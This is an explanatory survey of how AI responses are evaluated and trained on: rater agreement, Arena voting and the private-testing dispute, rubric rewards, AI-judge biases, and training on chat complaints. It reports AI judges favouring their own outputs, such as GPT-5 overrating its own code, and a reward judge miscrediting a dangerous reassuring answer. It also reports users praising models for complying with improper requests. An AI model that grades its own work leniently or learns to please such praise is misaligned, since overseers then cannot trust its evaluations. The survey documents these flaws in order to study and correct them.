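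Raters' guidelines affect what their verdicts measure. OpenAI told the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Given the same two answers, raters could therefore prefer one when labelling training data and the other in the final evaluation.

Most projects have raters compare two responses instead of scoring each one, because a comparison doesn't require raters to agree on what seven out of ten means. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts judging the look of images, tested both methods on the same 612 pairs. At least four of the five experts agreed on 65.6 percent of pairs when they compared the images directly, but on 52.7 percent when the researchers inferred the winner from separate scores.

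Raw agreement overstates what raters have in common, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. With a chance rate of 50 percent, the 73 percent agreement among InstructGPT's raters gives a kappa of 0.46. The 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers gives 0.26.

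The choice of raters matters too. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each comparison, and the experts gave different verdicts about half the time. Jha kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these and named opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

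Both groups nevertheless put the six models in the same order, partly because many of these differences cancel out in an average and partly by luck. Switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and Jha estimates that on a leaderboard of ten models this would change at least one position 86 percent of the time. Jha also suggests that the choice of raters may affect a reward model even when the averages agree, because the model learns from individual comparisons, but did not train one to check.

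Some disagreement between raters comes from differing principles rather than carelessness. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts judged chatbot responses differently because they followed different clinical philosophies, so averaging their scores could produce a standard that none of them holds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently people judged similar cases in a dataset about harm. It found a continuous spread instead of separate groups of good and bad raters, which means a developer can't simply dismiss a few bad ones.

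Careful reading seems to help raters agree. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the responses they were comparing. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while switching back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. A developer could use this switching to find comparisons that need another opinion.

Experts also sometimes disagree with the people who asked the questions. For *Search Arena* (2025), a site where people compare AI systems that search the web, three experts re-judged 100 votes and agreed with the user 68 percent of the time, excluding ties. *BigCodeArena* (2025) is a similar site for programming, where voters can run the code. Two experienced programmers re-judged 470 of its votes. One agreed with the original voter 80.4 percent of the time and the other 86.0 percent. They agreed with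 each other 83.2 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with the voters.

Agreement may have been higher because voters could run the code, although the tasks and the voters also differed. Voters with relevant training still make mistakes. When reviewers checked 133 votes cast by researchers on *SciArena* (2025), a site for questions about scientific literature, they found 73.7 percent clearly reasonable, 17.3 percent debatable and 9.0 percent wrong.

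### What public votes record

The best-known voting site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It scores each model by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of the votes between them that pick a winner.

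Voters can become more likely to reject both answers even when the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1 percent. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. However, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat throughout 2024.

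An acceptance threshold $r$ explains how both can be true. A voter who sees answers of quality $q_A$ and $q_B$ rejects both if

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise picks the better one. As people get used to better models, $r$ rises and they reject more pairs, but they can still tell which answer is better. Chen and colleagues found the same rise after controlling for the language and difficulty of the prompts. They also found it among repeat voters, although they could identify these only by internet address.

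Correcting for how much harsher voters became each month, as estimated from other pairs of unchanged models, cut the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could make the same correction by keeping a few old models in its evaluations. Without it, a fall in thumbs-ups after an update may only mean that users expect more, and labels from different years will mix different standards. An A/B test avoids the problem because similar users rate both versions in the same week.

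Voters respond to presentation as well as content. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry model used for the ranking. Controlling for these features changed the ranking. But *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 French votes, points out that the adjustment could not show whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. For example, a numbered list may make a weak answer look thorough, or it may make a recipe easier to follow.

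### The dispute over private testing

A public ranking gives developers something to optimise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. It found that some developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

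Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with models on the site. The team tested the effect by entering the same Cohere model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

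LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the identical entries had overlapping margins of error, that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, and that any developer could submit private versions if there was capacity. The two sides also disagree about how much testing several versions raises a score. Singh and colleagues give two figures from their simulation, about 100 points for ten versions and about 50 for twenty. LMArena objects that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

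Fresh votes correct for luck, as LMArena says. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 21 points, about the same as the duplicate entries, the luckiest would score roughly 20 points too high on average, and later votes would lower its score. But versions also differ in how much voters like them, and a version that voters prefer keeps that advantage in fresh votes. LMArena considers this useful because the site helps developers find their best models. That is true only if the version voters like best also serves users best.

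The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by public vote, differed from the one it released publicly. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised for human preference. They then added the released version to the site. Willison also criticised their first replies to Singh and colleagues for not addressing the incentive to submit dozens of versions and publish only the best score.

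Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 percent. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a training set from zero to 70 percent raised a model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. The extra data helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen with live voters.

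Singh and colleagues asked Arena to ban withdrawing scores and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, do neither. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. But a developer that wants a published score before release must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired.

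Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several statistical corrections. Since July 2025, the site has given less weight to comparisons between models that appear often. Since September 2025, it has filtered out voters with anomalous patterns and marked the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In May 2026, it corrected two biases in votes taken during ordinary chats, where people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier replies. These changes make the ranking a better measure of what voters prefer, but not of whether the preferred answers are true.

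### From written principles to rubric scores

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), the judge compared two responses using one principle, drawn at random from a short list that people had written. The principles were general, such as to choose the less harmful response, and the same list was used for every prompt.

Newer methods often give the judge a rubric, a checklist for one particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. A judge then decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share it meets:

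$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for those about avoiding a common mistake.

Suppose a user with high blood pressure asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen. One answer is long and careful, and the other is short and reassuring:

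| Criterion | Weight | Careful answer | Reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Is short and plain | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |

The careful answer wins, as it should. But if the reassuring answer mentions blood pressure only to say that ibuprofen won't affect it, and the judge wrongly counts this as the warning, the reassuring answer's score would rise to 1.0. Training would then favour that answer, even though it is dangerous. A rubric makes such a mistake easier to find because the developer can see which criterion the judge got wrong.

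Gunjal's team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which grades answers by criteria that physicians wrote. The model scored 23.9 percent when its reward came from a judge that marked answers from 1 to 10. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7 percent, and using a rubric based on the reference answer raised it to 35.9 percent. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8 percent, while rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer reached 32.0 percent.

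The best of these methods showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single overall mark instead of using the weighted sum, though this makes the reward harder to inspect. In another comparison, a fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt because it missed what particular questions required.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the medical answers, so some of the improvement may reflect what that model tends to score highly. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, provides better evidence. On that test, training with rubrics beat training with a plain 1-to-10 reward by up to 7 percent in relative terms. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining rubric rewards for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than using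 either alone.

### Measured biases in AI judges

Many judges compare two responses instead of scoring each one. Because the order can affect the verdict, a careful developer asks twice, once with each response first. A response that wins both times gets the point, and if the verdict changes, the developer records a tie.

Chance alone would produce some of these reversals. If a judge picks response A with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, the chance of two different verdicts is $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 50 percent. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals in 55.4 percent of cases, so the order must have influenced the judges. The study collected 9,312 verdicts on 194 prompts, using judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). The judges chose whichever response came first 77.8 percent of the time.

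Those models date from 2024. Jha tested three open models from 2026 and found that swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict in 44.6, 24.5 and 23.7 percent of comparisons. Asking in both orders removes the advantage of going first, but every reversed verdict becomes a tie, so the developer doesn't learn which answer is better. Changing the reply format can also change the verdict. One of Jha's judges gave the same verdict only 47.2 percent of the time when the required output changed from a structured record to a single character.

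Length is another source of bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave judges that handle both text and images an original response and a longer one with the same meaning. Some strongly preferred the longer one, and length biased the judges more than order did. Asking twice with the order swapped doesn't correct this, since the same response is longer both times. A developer can instead include length in the statistical model, as LMSYS did for votes, or balance it in the training pairs, as Meta did.

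A judge's preference for models from its own family is harder to measure, because those models may write better answers. Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges scored the same model's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0 percent of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the other three, a difference of about 7.6 percentage points. For the other families, the difference was 3.4 to 8.4 points. Much of the effect was associated with familiarity, meaning the probability the judge assigned to the text, although the team does not claim that familiarity caused it.

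Rubrics reduce AI judges' bias toward their own responses but do not remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response contains commas or whether code passes a test. It measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met. On the coding test, GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models, while for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5 was right on 97 percent of all the coding checks, so its ratio compares rare errors.

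On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to this self-preference bias than those about accuracy. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it, and was at least as accurate as any single judge. Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed also helped.

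In the same experiments, the 12 judges were wrong on 9 to 19 percent of criteria in the simple instruction checks. On the coding checks, error rates ranged from 3 percent for GPT-5 to 54 percent for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. A clear criterion is therefore not enough if the judge can't tell whether the response meets it. These figures combine wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, and the experiments did not vary how confident the answers sounded.

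When no program can determine whether an answer is right, developers compare AI judges' verdicts with people's. Gunjal's team took answers that medical practitioners had approved, deliberately altered a copy of each, and counted how often the judge scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and helped small ones most. This is a good test of whether a judge notices planted faults, but the faults in ordinary responses may be subtler.

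Agreement with human preferences is usually less clear-cut. In Awuni's study, two researchers working independently gave the same verdict on 266 of 400 comparisons, and the panel of judges matched them on 57.1 percent of those. Always choosing the most common verdict would have matched 42.1 percent. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a test for image generators, compared an AI judge with human voters on six pairs of models. The judge and the voters picked the same winner in every pair, but their estimates of the winner's share of the votes differed by up to 18 percentage points. A judge this accurate can help choose between two models but may be unreliable for estimating how much better one is.

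The result of such a check also depends on who supplies the labels. All three of Jha's judges agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests, but did not test, that the judges may have picked up crowdworkers' tastes during preference training.

### Adding a judge to users' feedback

Judges are much faster than people. On one workstation, each of Jha's judges gave 5,000 verdicts in 49 to 122 minutes, while the programmers who reviewed BigCodeArena votes had up to ten minutes for each. The measures differ in other ways that affect what a developer can safely use them for:

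| | Paid raters | Public votes | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Wages, highest for experts | Running a site that people want to use | Computing time |
| Speed | Minutes per careful verdict | Depends on traffic; Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes per model | Dozens of verdicts a minute on one machine |
| Consistency | Moderate agreement; varies with the group hired | Rankings fairly stable, standards rise | Repeatable with fixed settings, but sensitive to order and format |
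| What it often misses | Why the user asked | Factual errors and later results | Facts and results outside the text |

Since each measure misses something different, combining them seems a natural remedy. It works for errors that are independent. Suppose each of $n$ sources scores a response as its quality $q$, plus a bias $b$ that all of them share, plus an error $e_i$ of its own. Their average is

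$$\bar s = q + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

As $n$ grows, the separate errors cancel out and the average settles at $q + b$. Adding another source with the same bias makes the score more stable without making it more accurate.

The earlier business-plan example assumed a perfect measure of quality, and the flattering answer won once the weight on approval exceeded 0.5. If an AI judge supplies the quality score and overrates the flattering answer by 0.2, the gap in measured quality shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, and the flattering answer wins once the weight exceeds 0.17. If the judge overrates the flattering answer by more than 0.3, that answer wins even when users' approval has no weight.

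The same problem arises when a developer uses a judge to filter out bad training examples, because any fault the judge can't detect stays in the data. Judges from different companies may still favour the same kinds of answer, since their developers train them on similar text and similar human preferences. Checks that draw on different information are more useful. A program can run the code, a reference answer can expose a false claim, and a user who returns a week later can report whether the advice worked. In Gunjal's experiment, adding only a reference answer raised the trained model's score by 7.8 percentage points, with the same judge awarding the marks.

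## What conversation logs reveal and what models learn from them

When a user runs the code a chatbot wrote and pastes the error message back into the chat, the log records a test that no rater or AI judge carried out. Logs contain many reactions like this, and collecting them doesn't interrupt users. Most published work on them uses two public datasets. WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where many visitors were testing models rather than trying to get something done.

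### How often users react in words

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in both datasets. They labelled each user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. They took this scheme from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), which found 101 cases of feedback in 300 conversations. "Negative" is a broad label that includes a user who likes a chart and asks for a label on one axis.

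Liu's team labelled 109 conversations by hand. The labellers agreed well on what counted as praise, complaint or neither (kappa 0.74). The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat ones. Feedback was even more common in later messages, and praise was rare throughout.

These rates are too high to represent chat in general. The LMSYS sample included only conversations in which the earlier study had already found feedback. The WildChat sample included only conversations with at least two user messages, while most in the full dataset have only one. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 WildChat follow-ups. The model labeled 82 percent neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests.

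To study more conversations, Liu's team used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback. On the hand-labelled set, it found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged contained any. When it also had to distinguish praise from complaints, just 30 percent of the messages it marked as complaints had been labelled that way by the researchers. Any model trained on the detector's output therefore learns partly from mislabelled messages.

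The team then compared prompts that came before praise, prompts that came before complaints and random prompts. In both datasets, those before praise were slightly more toxic. The researchers read through them and found users thanking the model for not refusing an improper request. On LMSYS, these prompts also scored lowest for quality, at 0.18 against 0.31 for random ones, partly because some users praised the model to coax it into harmful tasks. On WildChat, they scored slightly above average. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so they explain few of the complaints.

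*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) tried a simpler measure, the tone of the user's next message. The study sampled 372 developers at Google and analyzed about 6,300 conversations they had over nine weeks with the coding assistant in the company's internal editor. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the tone of every message after the first. It tended to misclassify pasted error logs as angry, so the team added a step that separated the logs from the developer's own text.

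About 7 percent of the developers' messages were negative and 1 percent positive. They used the thumb buttons on only 0.6 percent of turns, so tone supplied more than 13 times as many signals. The automatic ratings matched the researchers' own labels 75 percent of the time. Developers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following four weeks, with a correlation of 0.15.

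Negative conversations lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. A signal that counts a continued conversation as a success, like one of the five Meta tried, could therefore reward failure in a work tool. Length is not a reliable sign of failure either, because a hard task can make a conversation both long and irritating. Nam and colleagues also note that tone reflects what the developer believes about the answer. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

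### Learning from unpaired labels

Users praise or complain about one response at a time, and to different prompts, while the usual preference methods need two responses to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement by training on single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

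Let $h$ measure how much likelier training has made a response than it was under the reference model:

$$h(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $h$ over the responses that the policy would now write, which is its KL divergence from the reference model. The loss on each example is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(h(x,y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - h(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

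With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\lambda_D$ at 1, a desirable response has a loss of 0.5 at the reference point $z_0$ and 0.27 when it is 10 above that point. If a crude change to the model makes a desirable response more likely, $z_0$ also rises and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the good response.

The loss is steepest at the reference point and almost flat far from it. When $\beta(h - z_0)$ is −5, a desirable response has about 1/38 as much influence on training as one at the reference point. KTO therefore makes little use of examples that are very unlikely under the model. This helps if the examples are mislabelled, but if the labels are right, the model learns too little from them.

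Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO) in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, one model scored 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO on the same data. KTO still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after the team discarded 90 percent of the desirable examples.

To make up for such an imbalance, they recommend choosing the weights so that

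$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. WildChat has about 17 complaints for every message of praise, so under this rule one message of praise would count for as much as 17 to 25 complaints. On a site where people often praise a model for giving in to a harmful request, that would greatly amplify a bad lesson.

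The labels in these experiments came from existing preference datasets, including one in which GPT-4 had scored the answers. The results show that a model can learn from unpaired labels, but not that reactions in a chat make good labels. Peng and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. They filtered WildChat follow-ups into 186,000 examples with four levels of satisfaction and trained reward models to predict the level. Their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7 percent on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge content regardless of style and length. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8 percent. On another test, RewardBench, their model scored 86.0, lower than most of the conventional models, the best of which scored 95.1. For a given amount of data, examples from ten times as many users produced a better reward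 model.

### Training on dissatisfaction

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its method around users' complaints because they are much more common than praise. It uses WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from WildChat in which GPT-4 labelled users' satisfaction. About 12 percent of the conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5 percent showed satisfaction.

DRIFT first trains briefly on 491 cases in which a user disliked one answer and accepted a revised one. It then works in rounds. For each complaint, the current model sees what the user objected to and writes a new answer, $y^+$. The answer that the user disliked, $y^-$, becomes the rejected one, and the model trains on the DPO loss:

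$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\,]\big)$$

This is the reward model's pairwise loss with $\beta h$ in place of the score. When both answers in a pair come from the current model, they become more alike as the model improves, so the model learns less from comparing them. Using an answer that a real user disliked as one of the pair keeps the two different. The team proves that this training improves true quality on average, but the proof assumes that new answers are better than the disliked ones often enough.

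The team tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model. The tests included WildBench, a set of demanding requests from real users, and AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. After two rounds of training on all the complaints, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench and from 37.7 to 46.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2. The 14-billion-parameter model rose from 55.1 to 58.3 and from 36.7 to 45.3 percent. Two other methods that learn partly from a model's own outputs did worse on both tests. Training with DRIFT did not make the model easier to trick into harmful answers or noticeably more toxic.

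Much of the AlpacaEval gain seems to come from longer answers. The 14-billion-parameter model's answers on WildBench became 22 percent longer. Correcting for length reduced the AlpacaEval gains from 8.9 to 3.0 points for the smaller model and from 8.7 to 1.4 for the larger.

It is also unclear how much the users' dissatisfaction contributed. When the smaller model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint, it still reached 51.0 on WildBench. When the team replaced the users' reactions with a synthetic dataset scored by GPT-4, the larger model reached 59.3, slightly more than with real complaints. The disliked answers came from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the team's results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 30.0 on WildBench, far below either Qwen model before training. DRIFT may partly work by teaching a model to write less like a weaker one. Rejecting randomly chosen old answers instead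 of disliked ones would test this.

### Learning from the words of a follow-up

KTO and DRIFT treat a complaint as a verdict on a whole answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use what the complaint says. Their method, a form of self-distillation, relies on the fact that a model can often correct an answer once it has read the user's objection. They show the model the conversation $x$ again, add the user's next message $o$ with an instruction to take it into account, and measure how likely the model would now be to write its original answer $y$. The difference is the answer's advantage:

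$$A(x,y,o) = \log \pi(y \mid x, o) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

It is the sum of one term for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step:

$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It uses no reward model or rater, and the model does not have to generate a new answer.

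In the team's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that it didn't follow the instruction. Suppose the model gave YES a probability of 0.5 before the complaint and gives it 0.6 with the complaint in its context. The advantage of YES is then $\log(0.6/0.5)$, or 0.18. Suppose also that the comma's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.05, because the model is now likely to stop after one word. The comma's advantage is −2.48. If the remaining words together add −0.15, the whole answer has an advantage of −2.45, making it about a twelfth as likely as before. Training therefore reinforces the correct YES and mainly discourages the comma that began the unwanted explanation, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the YES as well.

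The team trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which yielded about 50,000 follow-ups. These are the results for two sizes of Qwen3, with AlpacaEval corrected for length:

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
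| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The smaller model's decline on mathematics and coding was the only one of more than a tenth of a point. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the follow-up. Two versions of another open model, Olmo 3, improved by about a point on AlpacaEval. One also gained 1.8 points on creative writing, and their other scores changed very little.

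Further tests rule out some other explanations for the gains. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying them. When the next message was unrelated to the answer, the advantages were close to zero. Trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of the filtered set, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on mathematics and coding. Shuffling the follow-ups between conversations before training would show how much of the gain depends on their content.

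Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, combine verdicts with corrections. They train agents, which are models that act through other software, including OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on a person's own computer. After each action, a judge model looks at what happened next, whether a user's reply or a program's output, and extracts up to two signals. The evaluative signal is a majority vote on whether the action went well (+1), badly (−1) or neither (0). The directive signal exists only if the reply contains a usable correction, such as that the agent should have checked a file first. The judge turns the correction into a short hint, the agent's own model rescores its response with the hint in view, and training moves each token's probability towards the new value. The total loss adds the two:

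$$L = w_{\text{eval}}\,L_{\text{eval}} + w_{\text{dir}}\,L_{\text{dir}}$$

Both weights are 1 by default. Vague hints can change probabilities drastically, so the team caps the change for each token and prefers hints that leave the most likely tokens mostly unchanged.

Researchers measured how many sessions a model needed before its first reply suited a user three times in a row. When one model learned from three users at once, it needed an average of 10.3 sessions with both evaluative and directive signals, 14.1 with only the evaluative signal, and 29.7 with only the directive one. When each user had a separate model, it took 15.0 sessions with both signals. Mem0, a tool that stores notes about the user and leaves the model unchanged, took 15.1, so retraining a separate model for each user had almost no advantage over it.

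All these users were simulated. A language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher working on school mathematics problems, each with one simple preference. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments at least 100 tokens long, and the student wanted homework that did not look AI-written. Real users are less consistent, and the method does not check whether a preference like the student's should be satisfied. OpenClaw-RL's other results used feedback from tools and tests instead of users. In those experiments, adding a judge's score for every step raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 on tool-use tasks and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks with graphical interfaces.

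Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users to show that their method adapts to individuals. Within 200 interactions, the adapted model beat the original more than 95 percent of the time, but one language model both wrote the user's replies and judged the results. Their gains on general tests came from real conversations.

### Why the same complaints helped on one test and hurt on another

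Liu's team had a less encouraging experience with complaints. They took 20,000 conversations for each training run and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to the prompts. In one version it answered from scratch. In another it saw the disliked answer and the complaint, and wrote a revision. They then trained two open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers, and for comparison ran KTO on the raw praise and complaints. The results with WildChat data were:

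| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Revisions that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

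On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that people wrote for testing, the revisions beat new answers to random prompts in three of four comparisons across the two datasets. On WildBench, the revisions lost all four comparisons, and every loss was statistically significant.

This study conflicts with the others partly because they make different comparisons. DRIFT and self-distillation improved on the models they started from. Mistral also improved in this experiment, gaining about 51 points on WildBench when trained on the revisions. But it gained 75 points when trained on new answers to random prompts, so most of its progress came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, and using the complaints made the result worse. Liu's team could see this only because they had trained a matching model without complaints.

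The results on the two tests may differ because a complaint often adds a requirement that the prompt did not contain. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan, training on the revised answer teaches the model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. WildBench requests average 499 tokens, against 92 for MT-Bench, and tend to spell out what the user wants. Reward model scores support this explanation. On WildChat, the revision scored higher than an answer written from scratch 44 percent of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but only 9 percent of the time when it was given just the original request.

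Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges instead. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. According to an AI judge, seeing the complaint raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. Yet when a judge compared the two revisions directly, it usually preferred the one written without the complaint, seemingly because it favored changes of style over corrections. Even when only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one.

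The evidence is stronger for errors the team planted in good answers, because the right correction was known. For these errors, people's labels agreed closely with the check for whether a revision had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.81). For real complaints, the kappa was only 0.24. The study also did not train any model on the revised answers.

Poor judging alone cannot explain Liu's results, because GPT-4 graded both MT-Bench and WildBench with the same instructions. It could still contribute if judges make more mistakes on harder questions, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs of this. A judge was right 88 percent of the time on problems it could fix without help, but 72 percent on those it could fix only with feedback. The feedback detector's errors may also have made the revisions worse. When it mistook a new request for a complaint, GPT-4o-mini would have revised a good answer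 to fit an unrelated message. But these errors do not explain why the revisions helped on MT-Bench.

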